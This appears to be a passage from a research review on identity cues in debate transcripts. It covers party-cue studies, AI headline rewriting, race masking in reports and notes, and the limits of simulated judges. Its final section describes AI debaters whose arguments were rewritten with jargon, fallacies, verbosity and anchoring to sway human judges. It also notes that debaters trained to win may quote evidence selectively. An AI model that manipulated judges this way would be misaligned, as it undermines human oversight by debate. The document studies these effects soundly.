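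A much larger experiment tested whether a party cue makes people less open to arguments against their party's position. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) covered 24 policy issues, including the estate tax, and used 48 short messages containing arguments and evidence. According to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters rated their agreement with policies on a seven-point scale. Before each answer, they saw their own leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that Trump supported waterboarding terrorism suspects, and some read a message citing a Senate report that such methods rarely produce reliable intelligence.

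Researchers can compare all four groups to check whether the cue weakens the message's effect. As an invented example, suppose Trump voters who see neither the cue nor the message rate a policy 4.0 on average. Seeing only Trump's support raises the average to 4.8, and seeing only the opposing message lowers it to 3.6. If people weigh the cue and the message separately, those who see both should average about 4.4, because the message still lowers the rating by 0.4. If the cue makes them dismiss the message, their average should stay close to 4.8.

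Participants' actual answers were consistent with people weighing the leaders' positions and the messages separately. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the messages did, but Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found no evidence that these positions made the messages less effective. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reproduced the main results, which held up under several further checks. A mistake in the analysis is therefore unlikely, but we can't tell from the reproduction whether a new sample reading different messages would respond the same way.

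The result is partly reassuring for someone cleaning debates, because these voters kept listening to arguments after they saw a party name. If judges stopped listening at that point, double rewriting would give misleading estimates. But a judge can listen to every argument and still decide by party. In the invented example, the message had its full effect on people who had seen the cue, and they still ended up more favourable to the policy than people who had seen neither the cue nor the message.

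These messages also differ from a debate in two ways. The leader's position came without reasons, while in real politics it usually comes with talking points from friendly media, as MIT Sloan notes. A debater can also give a position and the reasons for it together. The second difference is that the cue gave a leader's view of the policy without naming the message's author. A judge who hears that a Democrat made the traffic forecast might discount the forecast itself, which this experiment did not test.

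Policy information might weaken party cues through its content or by making people think harder as they read it. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested the effects of information and effort separately in two large experiments. Information about the policy reduced the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. This fits Cohen's finding that students who followed their party had read just as carefully. It also suggests that telling debate judges to concentrate will do little to reduce the effect of party names, while a debate that explains the policy well might do more.

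People who rely less on the party cue are not necessarily judging the policy on its merits. In its summary of the experiments, NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* raises the possibility that some people use policy details as new signals of what their group is supposed to think. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* partly supports this idea. In that experiment, details had the most influence relative to party cues when they made clear whether a policy was liberal or conservative, by showing which values were at stake and which groups it would help or hurt. Debater B's electrician and union members are details of this kind. They are important information about the charge, but the judge may also use them to work out which side to be on.

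### Party cues in longer texts

The experiment most like removing identity cues from a transcript used news articles. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, suspected that earlier studies exaggerated the influence of parties because they used invented reports, which state the parties' positions more bluntly than newspapers do and often say less about the policy. He sampled 70 real articles about political proposals, prepared versions of each with and without the party cues, and tested them on representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinions about the policies.

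A debate about the congestion charge would give judges several turns of argument about traffic, buses and household costs. On this evidence, party cues should matter less in such a debate than in a survey question that says only "Democrats support a $9 charge. Do you?" This is an extrapolation, since no one in these experiments read a debate. The prediction could also fail for debaters trained to win, because their cues may be much more obvious than any in a newspaper.

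A modest effect can still decide a close debate, but detecting it takes many judges. To get evidence for a 4.5-point fall in the party gap as strong as the panel of 800 gave for an 18-point fall, a study would need 12,800 judges, slightly more people than Skytte recruited.

### Is it biased to rely on a party label?

Suppose a large study confirms that identity cues widen the party gap on the congestion charge by 11 points. Many researchers would object to calling this an 11-point bias, because a judge can learn something useful from a party's position.

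The case for calling the effect of party labels a bias rests on the idea that citizens should judge a policy by what it does. Ferrari calls a party cue biasing when people judge a policy by the party's endorsement instead of the policy's content, though he adds that opinions formed this way need not be wrong. The danger is that people support a policy they would have rejected on reflection. For example, Cohen's stringent plan gave poor families less money for less time. Liberals who read about it without a party cue disliked it, while those who were told their party endorsed it supported it.

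People also seem unaware of the influence. Cohen's students rated from 1 to 7 how much each factor had contributed to their opinion. In the first study, they gave the details of the plan 5.71 and the views of a typical Democrat or Republican 3.25. In the later studies, students who had seen a party cue did not rate the parties' influence significantly higher than those who hadn't. If they had been deliberately using the party as evidence, we would expect more of them to say so. This isn't decisive, because people are often wrong about why they hold an opinion, and AI judges also leave labels that changed their choices out of their explanations.

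In some tasks, party is the best evidence available. Bergan and colleagues asked members of the public and state legislators to predict how randomly chosen members of Congress had voted on prominent bills. Participants saw each member's party and a varying number of other facts, but the researchers designed the task so that only party was useful. State legislators did much better than the public and were more likely to give the irrelevant facts less weight, but there was evidence that both groups did worse when they saw more irrelevant facts. Somebody who relies less on party after reading more may therefore be judging less well. If debater A predicts that the council will vote to spend the money on buses, a judge should consider which party controls the council.

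Whether the charge is fair to an electrician is a different sort of question, because no later vote will reveal the answer. But a party label can still help a judge who doesn't know exactly what a policy contains. Dolan's *Voters use left and right political labels as mental shortcuts* (*PsyPost*, 2026) reports that voters use the words "left" and "right" to guess where politicians stand on policies. In Cohen's fourth study, people made similar guesses about a policy itself.

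In that study, 49 liberal students read about a government programme that guaranteed job training and work to poor people. About half of them also read that Democrats opposed it and Republicans supported it. The students then wrote editorials, which they believed would inform real policymakers. Of those who saw no party cue, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, compared with 29% of those who read that Democrats opposed it.

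The two groups imagined different programmes. Students who saw the party cue were more likely to describe menial work or low pay, and those who didn't were more likely to describe good wages and effective training. The report was consistent with either description. It is ordinary, and often correct, to infer that a programme is harsh if your own party opposes it. But it also means that information equivalence failed, because the party name changed what students believed about other features of the programme.

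In Cohen's study, half the students in each group read general arguments for the programme, and the other half read scientific evidence that it worked. The party cue made the general arguments seem weaker but not the scientific evidence, yet students who read the evidence turned against the programme just as much. This is harder to explain as inference, because they apparently recognised a strong case and went with their party anyway. But each of the four groups had only about a dozen students, so Cohen could easily have missed a difference. Evidence that a programme raises employment also doesn't rule out that the jobs are menial, so inference could still explain the result.

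### Trying to tell inference from loyalty

To test why people follow party cues, Ferrari warned some participants that partisans tend to adopt their party's position, and that relying on the party without considering the policy could lead them to support things they otherwise wouldn't. People who use the party as a shortcut to the policy's content should rely on it less once they learn that the shortcut is unreliable. There is less reason to expect the warning to work if people follow the party out of attachment to it.

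When the cue said that Republicans in Congress supported a policy, the warning reduced its influence by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and by 6 points among Democrats, though the result for Democrats was only marginally significant. When the cue reversed the parties' positions, the warning had no significant effect. It did make partisans less confident that they could tell what was in a policy from the parties' positions. So some people were probably using the party as a shortcut, but it is hard to see why they would do so for only one arrangement of the parties.

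A researcher could give the same warning to half the judges who read a debate transcript with its identity cues left in. This would take almost no extra work and wouldn't change the transcript. But some warned judges might only be trying to look fair, so a smaller party gap after a warning would be weaker evidence than a smaller gap after removing the cues.

A party label can affect trust in a speaker more than support for what the speaker is discussing. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tested this with messages about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more than one from the other party, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Support for the technology was only about 0.4 higher in both groups when the messenger was from their own party. A debate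 judge who has to decide which speaker to believe may therefore react more strongly to party than one who has to decide which policy is better. The instructions to judges should be identical for every version of the transcript, and any report of the results should quote them.

On factual claims, the direction in which a label changes people's trust gives a clue to whether that trust is well placed. If the label "Democrats on the council" makes Democratic judges more confident that the charge will cut traffic by 15% and Republican judges less confident, one group has moved away from the truth. Both may still have had sensible reasons, if they have heard different things about the council's record. *Endorsements vs. information* found a similar pattern in experiments on COVID-19 messages, where an endorsement from President Trump polarised people's willingness to be vaccinated. Expert guidance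 and nonpartisan information often raised willingness and rarely had a polarising effect.

The same reasoning doesn't work for values. A party that wants lower taxes on drivers is a good guide only for people who also want that, so Democrats and Republicans can react to the same label in opposite ways without either being mistaken. Political debates mix questions of fact and value, so it would help to ask judges about a few factual claims separately from the verdict.

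Juncosa and colleagues tested how party labels affect the quality of people's work, using notes that correct misleading political posts. People first wrote a note alone and then revised it with a partner, and experts rated each note's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Working together improved the notes by 0.76 points when partners did not know each other's party, but by only 0.16 when they did. The gain was also smaller in pairs from the same party, so hostility between parties can't fully explain the difference. These labels described a partner rather than the author of an argument, but the result contrasts with the task of predicting votes in Congress, where knowing someone's party improved people's judgments.

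### Why a cue effect is not an effect of partisanship

In *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, Coppock (2025) reviews *The Power of Partisanship*, a book about the consequences of growing partisan feeling. He reanalysed the book's experiments and found credible evidence that a party's support for a policy makes its own partisans like the policy more and the other party's partisans like it less. He argues that this is not evidence for the book's main argument about what stronger partisanship does to political and everyday life.

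The experiments randomly assigned the cues but not people's partisanship. To measure the effect of partisanship, a researcher would have to make some people more partisan and compare them with others. Republicans and Democrats already differ in their values, their news sources and probably how often they drive into city centres, and any of these differences could explain why they react differently to the same words.

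The same limit applies to debate transcripts with identity cues removed, because the researcher randomly assigns judges to a version of the transcript but not to a party. If removing the cues narrows the gap between Democratic and Republican judges by 11 points, then the cues had moved the two groups apart. This doesn't show that the judges' attachment to their party was the reason, or that less partisan judges would have ignored the cues.

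Some researchers have tried to separate attachment to a party from agreement with its policies. This is difficult because people who learn someone's party can roughly guess that person's views, and vice versa. Two prominent attempts reached nearly opposite conclusions about why Americans dislike members of the other party. Dias and Lelkes (2022), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, concluded that party identity is the main cause and that policy views matter largely because they reveal a person's party. Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023), in *Is Affective Polarization Driven by Identity, Loyalty, or Substance?*, found that when policy agreement and party loyalty conflict, people care much more about the policy. They argued that earlier experiments could not show an effect of identity by itself.

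Both studies are about feelings towards other people, so they don't show how a judge would vote on a congestion charge. But they disagree about whether people are reacting to party or policy, which is also unclear when judges read a cleaned transcript. If Dias and Lelkes are right, B's position may influence judges mainly by revealing B's party, and removing the party names leaves most of the problem. If Orr and colleagues are right, some apparent reactions to a party name are really reactions to the policies that judges associate with it.

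A debate researcher could make some progress by asking judges whether they support congestion charges a few weeks before the experiment. Some Republicans will favour them and some Democrats will oppose them. If Republicans who favour them still turn against debater A after reading that Democrats support the charge, opposition to congestion charges in general can't be the reason. These Republicans might still suspect that this particular charge is badly designed, and there may be too few of them for a precise estimate.

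### What a change in verdicts shows on each view

The 11 points measure how far the verdict depended on the cues, not how far it should have. Someone who thinks judges should consider only the arguments will treat the 11 points as error and trust the cleaned verdict more than the original. Someone who thinks party labels are evidence will say that the editor removed information along with any temptation to vote by party, so the cleaned verdict could be worse.

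The best remedy also depends on why judges turn against the charge. If they do so because they assume a Democratic council will spend the money on something other than buses, it may be best to tell them what the law says about the money, and the party name could stay. If they turn against it regardless of what they learn about the money, the forecast and the exemptions, there is a stronger case for removing the name.

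Training can teach debaters to exploit even a judge's reasonable use of labels, though. A judge may be right to take notice when a Republican councillor supports the charge, but a debater rewarded for winning will learn to quote the one Republican who supports it and leave out the nine who don't. B's best defence is to mention the other nine.

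## Experiments that rewrite or mask text to hide identity

Removing identity cues from a debate transcript changes the speaker's language as well as the party name. The most useful evidence on the effects of such changes comes from researchers who softened partisan headlines and others who hid race in police reports and medical notes.

### Softening partisan headlines

Feroz and Kunst tested whether conservatives would trust liberal headlines more after an AI model toned them down. They took 20 recent opinion headlines from MSNBC, each with a one-line description, and kept the ten that a group of conservatives trusted least. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote each one twice, once by swapping charged words and once by reframing whole sentences. Here is one headline in its three versions.

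| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" |
| Word swap | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" |
| Reframed | "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" |

In the first study, 176 conservatives read the ten headlines, some original and some with swapped words, and rated their trust in each one from 1 to 7. The swaps raised trust by only 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17). The swaps also made no reliable difference to how biased the headlines seemed, whether they seemed to tell the whole story, or how open readers were to the writer's perspective.

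People did notice the softer wording when they could compare. Another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and rated the bias of the word-swapped versions at 59.4 out of 100, compared with 63.1 for the originals. So a researcher who checks a cleaned debate by showing readers both versions may find an improvement that makes no difference to a judge who reads only one.

The second study tested the reframed headlines on 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Trust rose by 0.37 points among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals. Conservatives also found the reframed headlines less biased. Liberals didn't rate them worse on any measure, even though they could have resented them as a watered-down version of their own side's headlines.

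Feroz and Kunst conclude that readers react more to how a headline frames an issue than to single words. That may be right, but the deeper rewrite made several changes at once. It replaced liberal cues with conservative ones, hedged the claim about discrimination, and gave the White House a respectable motive that was not in the original description. Under the headline above, MSNBC wrote that the White House was "making it easier for businesses to discriminate". In the reframed description, the White House "intends to simplify hiring regulations", which "could permit" discrimination.

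The liberals' ratings help a little to separate these influences. Liberals have no obvious reason to like conservative-sounding language, so their extra 0.16 points probably came from something else, such as the calmer tone or the hedging, and conservatives presumably responded to that too. The other 0.21 points of the conservatives' increase were specific to them (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.37). Some of this could come from removing liberal cues and some from adding conservative ones. A debate needs a rewrite that only removes cues, which Feroz and Kunst didn't test.

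A conservative who trusts a headline more may still disagree with it. Similar edits could therefore affect a debate verdict less than they affect trust.

### The cost in changed claims

The deeper rewrite changed the content more often. Conservative raters reported a changed factual claim in 38.1% of judgments, compared with 24.0% for the word swaps, and the average rating for similarity of meaning fell from 5.74 to 5.31 out of 7.

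Anyone removing identity cues from a debate faces the same trade-off. The light edit kept more of the content but had no measurable effect on readers' reactions. The edit that did change their reactions also changed more claims. Some of the extra trust may have come from those changed claims, because a headline that accuses Trump of less is easier for a conservative to accept.

Feroz and Kunst checked for this by adding each headline's similarity rating to their statistical model, and the effects hardly changed. This is weak reassurance because both versions of a headline have the same rating and chance decided which version each person read, so adding the rating could hardly have changed the estimate. Testing whether trust rose most for the headlines whose meaning changed most would be more informative, although ten headlines are very few for that.

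The two percentages would also be easier to interpret with a baseline, because some raters will probably report a changed claim even when two texts differ only trivially. A debate researcher could measure how often this happens by including a few pairs that differ only in punctuation.

Even when an edit rarely alters any one claim, the chance that it alters at least one grows with the length of the text. Suppose an edit has a 2% chance of altering any given claim, and a debate contains 30 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim changes is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At 5% per claim, it is about 79%.

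The trade-off is mildest for party names and worst for words like "attack", which partisan writers use often and which express both the accusation and the writer's allegiance.

### Why simulated judges cannot replace people

Feroz and Kunst's experiments show why a researcher shouldn't rely on simulated judges to predict how people will react, even though they cost almost nothing and recruiting hundreds of human judges for each version of a transcript is expensive. They simulated each human participant by giving an AI model that person's age, sex, race and questionnaire scores, then showed it the same versions of the same headlines. The table shows how much each rewrite changed the ratings.

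| Rewrite and readers | Rating | People | Simulated by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swap, conservatives | Trust | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Word swap, conservatives | Perceived bias | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Reframing, conservatives | Trust | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Reframing, conservatives | Perceived bias | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Reframing, liberals | Trust | +0.16 | +0.10 |

The simulated conservatives showed an effect of the word swaps that people did not. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and all five produced the same error on all four measures.

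The researchers could not have known from the simulated data alone that the simulated effect on trust was too large. Its confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 0.32, which is narrower than the human interval and lies entirely above it. Adding more simulated readers would have narrowed the interval further without correcting the estimate.

The simulations came closer to the human ratings on the reframed headlines, where people did react. But a debate researcher mostly wants to know how far cleaning brings the two parties together, and o3-mini overestimated that effect by about a factor of two. Reframing raised trust by 0.21 points more among conservatives than among liberals when people did the rating, and by 0.44 points more in o3-mini's simulation. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframing, but liberals did not.

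The models also mispredicted which people would respond to reframing. It worked best on people who distrusted the media, and its effect did not depend on how strongly they identified with their political side. All six models predicted that it would raise trust most among strong identifiers. People also trusted headlines much more when they had seen the topic in the news, but the same familiarity scores barely affected the simulated readers' trust. Perhaps a model playing a conservative relies on a stereotype of someone whose politics determine all their judgments.

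These models date from 2025 or earlier and all come from one company, so newer ones may do better. However, GPT-5 was no more accurate than the older models, and it overestimated the effect the most on several measures. Researchers can only find out whether a newer simulated judge is accurate by comparing it with people reading the same kind of text, which removes most of the savings. None of this applies when an AI model is the real judge of a debate, because the researcher then wants to measure the model's own reactions.

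### How well models change political style

Style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, and researchers have worked on political versions of it for years. Lai, Hangya and Fraser tested Meta's Llama 3 on six kinds of style, including Democratic and Republican language, in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (2024). They scored each rewrite on whether a classifier recognised the new style, how well it kept the original meaning, and how fluent it was.

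When asked to make polite sentences impolite, the model copied the input exactly in 34% of its answers. An existing method for finding which of the model's internal units, or neurons, respond to each style picked out sets for Democratic and Republican text that overlapped by about 95%. To make the model change the style more, the researchers switched off the neurons that responded only to the original style. In their tests on formality and politeness, this brought the output closer to the new style but made it less fluent, so they had to repair the sentences with a second method.

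Current models are far more capable than Llama 3 and can easily produce partisan or neutral text on request. But an exact copy of the original still gets a perfect score for preserving content, so a high content score is little evidence that a rewrite succeeded unless readers or a classifier also confirm that the identity cues are gone.

Worked examples in the prompt can make a model's edits lighter. To build *WETBench* (2025), a set of tests for detecting AI-written text on Wikipedia, researchers had models rewrite biased passages to meet the site's neutrality policy. The paper reports that models changed fewer words when the prompt included more examples, apparently because they imitated the light edits humans had made. The scores for meaning and neutrality hardly changed. An editor of debates could also encourage lighter edits by showing the model several turns that a person has already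 cleaned.

Even light edits can change a text's meaning, and a measure of shared words won't show the change. The word-swapped headline about Trump keeps 11 of the original's 13 words but weakens the accusation.

A model may also tone down some speakers' language more than others'. *Polistemics* gave three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, short statements of what German and Dutch parties believe and asked them to explain each party's position. The models almost never praised or condemned a party, but they toned down its rhetoric in 9% to 17% of cases, depending on which of three AI raters scored the answers.

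Among the German parties, the softening was strongest for the far-right AfD and weakest for the centre-left SPD. When the researchers hid the party names, GPT-5.4 kept more of the original rhetoric, especially the AfD's. Hiding the names had no such effect in the Dutch data. The AI raters agreed less about softening than about the other signs of partiality, so small differences between parties may not be reliable.

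If an editing model does the same to a debate, one side will sound milder than the other after cleaning, which could change the party gap. An easy precaution is to swap out the party names with search and replace before giving the model the transcript. The model can still infer the parties from their positions, so somebody should also compare how much milder each side has become.

### Where the partisanship in a text lies

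How much partisanship an editor can remove depends on whether it lies mostly in wording or in choice of topic. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, studied this in transcripts of more than 400,000 American news programmes from 2013 to 2025. GPT-4o rated segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and human coders largely agreed with its ratings. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from eight yes-or-no features. Six recorded whether a segment supported, criticised or blamed each party or its views, and the other two recorded whether it used inflammatory language and whether it focused on facts.

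These eight features explained 73% of the variation in the ratings. A neural network given a detailed numerical summary of the whole transcript explained 80%. In the simpler model, a segment with none of the features scores about 50. Supporting Republican views adds 17.1 points and blaming Democrats adds 6.8, for a total of about 74. Inflammatory language adds only 1.2.

The 1.2 for heated wording is misleading because both sides use inflammatory language. It probably makes a conservative segment sound more conservative and a liberal one more liberal, so a single average for both will be close to zero. The comparison between 73% and 80% is better evidence of how much wording matters, because it suggests that everything else in the transcript, including its vocabulary, added fairly little. This evidence is somewhat circular, since the researchers found the eight features by reading GPT-4o's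 explanations of its own ratings. The six party features kept their direction and importance when the researchers corrected the analysis with human labels.

The three broadcast networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, came out close to neutral, partly because of the topics they covered. They spent about three-quarters of their airtime on crime and miscellaneous subjects such as weather, which were the least partisan topics on every channel. They were also less partisan than the cable channels on each topic.

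Congressional speech seemed more promising, since Gentzkow and colleagues traced the recent growth in partisanship there mainly to Republicans and Democrats using different words for the same topic. The two findings are compatible because Gentzkow's team counted two-word phrases, and a phrase like "death tax" is both a choice of words and an attack on a policy.

The television results are discouraging for debates. The rules require a debater to support one side and attack the other, so an editor can't remove the support or the attacks.

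### Hiding race in police reports

American prosecutors often decide whether to charge a suspect mainly by reading a police report. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) wrote a program for one large district attorney's office that hides clues to race in these reports. It replaces explicit mentions of race, hair and eye colour, names and places with placeholder descriptions. A named woman becomes "Victim 1" throughout, so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. The program has to mask "Black" in "Black male" but not in "black jacket". In 30 reports that a person had also masked by hand, it caught 97% of what it should have, and 93% of its masks were correct.

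The researchers then measured how well people and classifiers could still tell whether a suspect was Black. They used the AUC, which is the chance of correctly picking out which of two reports involves a Black suspect when only one does. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the guesser saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Classifier, full report without the suspect's recorded race | 0.92 |
| Classifier, masked report | 0.75 |
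| Human reader, masked report | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Classifier, alleged crime only | 0.63 |

The last row is the sensible baseline, since a prosecutor has to know the alleged crime. Compared with that baseline, the masked text gave the human reader little extra information but still gave the classifier some. The human result comes from one member of the research team who had practised on 15 reports. A prosecutor with years of experience in the same city might do better.

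Masking did not noticeably change the prosecutors' decisions. They charged 57% of cases with a masked review and 52% of those without one, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the type of case and the prosecutor. But the same office had shown little sign of racial bias in earlier charging decisions, so there may have been no bias for the masking to correct. Similarly, if removing identity cues from a debate changes the verdict only slightly, the judge may have had little bias to begin with.

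After reading only the masked report, the prosecutors leaned towards charging in 68% of cases, but after seeing the full file they charged in 57%. The extra evidence in the file may explain the whole difference. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also suggest that prosecutors could be harsher towards people without names. Removing names and personal details from a debate might likewise affect judges for reasons unrelated to party.

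In 2022 California passed a law requiring prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a report with race removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated an AI successor to the earlier program, which prosecutors used on at least 119,000 cases in 2025. They asked whether the successor removes the information the law lists, and whether a reader could still infer race from the remaining text.

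It does well on the first question, since only 3.3% of 1,067 reports still contained a name, a mention of race or a listed physical description. An earlier version missed something in 30% of reports, counting places it was also supposed to hide, because its instructions didn't cover abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The figure fell to 6.7% after the researchers studied the errors and rewrote the instructions, but they measured this on the same reports whose errors they had studied. Debate transcripts will probably also contain cues that the first instructions miss, so it would help to keep some transcripts aside for the final check.

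The program also compares each masked report with the original to catch unwanted rewriting, and it tries again if more than about 10% of the characters have changed for reasons other than masking. A debate editor could use the same check, but a 10% limit would miss a single altered verb.

Removing everything on the list still left clues to race. The researchers had an AI model rate the clues in 1,445 reports, including names, neighbourhoods, clothing and cars. They then predicted whether the arrested person was white, leaving out the clues that each kind of masking would remove. Within a single county, the AUC was 0.821 with all the clues and 0.702 without those the law covers. It fell to 0.627 when they also left out places and more physical details, which the program masks but the law doesn't mention. With only the basic facts that the prosecutor must know anyway, such as the alleged offence,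 the AUC was 0.529.

A simple fraction makes these numbers easier to compare:

share of removable clues removed = (original score − masked score) / (original score − baseline score).

The law's list removes (0.821 − 0.702)/(0.821 − 0.529), or about 41%. The program's longer list removes about 66%. Both figures assume the masking misses nothing. For the classifier in the 2021 study, the same calculation gives 59%.

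Walia and colleagues did not try to remove the remaining cues. For example, a victim's words may contain dialect that hints at race, but a prosecutor should read what the victim actually said. Debater B's union halls pose a very similar problem, because the cue is part of the evidence.

Better evidence on how masking affects decisions may come soon. In *Blind Justice*, a trial registration with the same title as the earlier study, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) planned to randomise race-blind review and measure any change in charging. Walia and colleagues say they recently finished such a trial but don't give its results.

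### Cues that people miss and models find

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether classifiers could tell Black patients from white patients in nurses' notes after every word that directly identified a patient's race was deleted. The notes covered nearly 58,000 patients at two American hospitals. The classifiers could still tell the two groups apart, with an AUC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. At the first hospital, also deleting the 25 most predictive words for each group lowered the AUC only to 0.73.

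Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common among Black patients. Others reflected what the nurses chose to write, such as "bruising", which would not be on any list of racial terms. Nurses mentioned bruising and pale skin more often in notes on white patients, and were more likely to call Black patients "difficult".

When 42 physicians tried the same task on ten notes, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time, although there were only 43 such answers. Asking readers whether they noticed cues is therefore a poor substitute for having them guess and counting the correct answers.

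The comparison between the model and the physicians was uneven, so it doesn't show that models can detect race where physicians can't. The researchers deliberately chose four notes that their model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The model would therefore have scored only about 50% on the same ten notes. Its high AUC also came from combining all the notes from a patient's stay. The physicians' result shows that race was hard to identify from those ten notes, but not how well physicians would do with a full set.

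Adam and colleagues also tested whether leftover clues can affect a decision. They paired real notes with invented treatment decisions, in which white patients were treated more often than equally ill Black patients. A model trained on those decisions learned part of the bias, even though race was never mentioned in the notes. A gap of 30 percentage points in the training data led to a gap of nearly 10 points in the model's recommendations. An AI judge trained on partisan people's verdicts could also learn to favour a party, and removing identity cues from its transcripts would only partly prevent this.

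A neutral tone doesn't show that an AI model has missed the cues either. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after the training that turns it into a helpful assistant. Before this training, the model often continued political sentences in a partisan voice. Afterwards, it gave balanced summaries. But a simple classifier could still identify the party behind a congressional tweet from the trained model's internal activity, as in the experiment described earlier. On ordinary prompts, this information no longer shaped what the model wrote. Only comparing verdicts can show whether the same would hold when it picks the winner of a debate.

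### Guessing the sides in a cleaned debate

These studies suggest that a classifier, as well as the readers described earlier, should guess each debater's party. The classifier and the readers guess separately from a one-line statement of the debater's position, the original transcript and the cleaned transcript, with different readers for each. An AI debater has no party, so the correct answer is the party that its cues pointed to in the original transcript.

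In the earlier example, readers identified A's party 75% of the time from the position alone, 95% from the original transcript and 78% from the cleaned one. By the formula above, cleaning removed (95 − 78)/(95 − 75), or 85%, of the removable clues. If the classifier scores 80%, 98% and 90% in the same three conditions, cleaning removed only 8/18, or 44%, of the removable clues for the classifier. The classifier's figure is more relevant if an AI model will judge the debate.

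Estimating these percentages precisely takes many guesses. With 200 readers for each version, the 3-point difference between the cleaned transcript and the position alone has a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 11 points. If the true difference were 11 points, more than half of the removable clues would remain.

The classifier first has to work on the original transcripts. Walia and colleagues tried a second classifier that used a numerical summary of each report, and its AUC was only 0.673 even on unmasked reports. They concluded that they had too few reports to train it properly. If a classifier that weak fails to guess the party in a cleaned debate, its failure is only weak evidence that the cleaning worked.

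Editing can't remove the clue in debater A's position, because the judge has to know which side A is arguing for, just as a prosecutor has to know the alleged crime. If three-quarters of the people who argue publicly for congestion charges are Democrats, anyone who knows this can always guess "Democrat" and be right 75% of the time. A's choice of arguments is a further clue, and the editor is supposed to keep the arguments too.

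Researchers can test the wording separately by holding the position fixed. A debater could write two speeches supporting the congestion charge from the same list of points, one for a Democratic audience and one for a Republican audience. An editor then cleans both, and readers see the pair and guess which speech was for which audience. Since both speeches take the same position and make the same points, readers should be right only about half the time if the editor has removed all the partisan wording. If they are right 65% of the time, the editor has missed some of it.

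Researchers can also choose topics that divide each party internally, such as whether a town should allow taller buildings near its station. A debater's position then reveals much less about party, and a good edit can bring readers' guesses close to chance. On abortion or gun control, most readers will know which party a debater sounds like from the position alone.

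## Experiments on AI debates that vary the style or the judge

Researchers have to compare verdicts to find out whether the remaining cues matter. Liu and colleagues did this for other features of a debater's style in their detective-story experiment.

### Manipulating one side of a detective debate

The experiment used four short mysteries. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One AI debater correctly accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels dent thick carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. Judges read only the debate and earned an extra $0.50 if they chose the side that accused the real culprit.

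Each debate had six turns. The two sides set out the facts, made their accusations and then rebutted each other. To manipulate one side, the researchers had a model write that side's accusation and rebuttal again using one of four techniques:

- Jargon puts ordinary facts into technical language, so that a discrepancy over timing becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency".
- Fallacies are errors of reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
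- Verbosity makes the argument longer by adding another supporting reason.
- Anchoring keeps returning to one early point and measures everything else against it.

The researchers applied each technique to each side of each story, in two versions. With four unmanipulated debates, this made 68 debates in total. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

The other side's turns stayed the same. Its rebuttal could have quoted words that no longer appeared, so Liu and colleagues used their content plan to give the model a fixed statement of the opponent's claim and told it to answer that statement instead of the opponent's wording.

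On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side.

| Technique | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

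No single technique had a statistically significant effect. Only 72 to 76 people judged debates using each technique, so the study could easily have missed real effects of this size. It also can't show which technique works best.

### What the 8.6 points measure

The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the votes when it was manipulated and 49.7% when its opponent was. Half the difference, 8.6 points, is the average effect of manipulating one side.

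The comparison with unmanipulated debates gave less consistent results. The first side won 70.8% of the votes in those debates. Manipulating its opponent lowered that share by 21 percentage points, as we would expect, but manipulating the first side itself also lowered it by 4 points. Only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so chance could explain the 4-point drop. But a test of cleaned transcripts also compares a version with cues to one without them, and the experiment has the least data for that comparison.

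The 8.6 points also reflect more than style. Verbosity gives the judge another reason with its own supporting facts, and a judge may be right to find two reasons more convincing than one. Anchoring changes where earlier information reappears, and a fallacy changes the reasoning. Jargon comes closest to changing only the wording, but its estimated effect could be due to chance.

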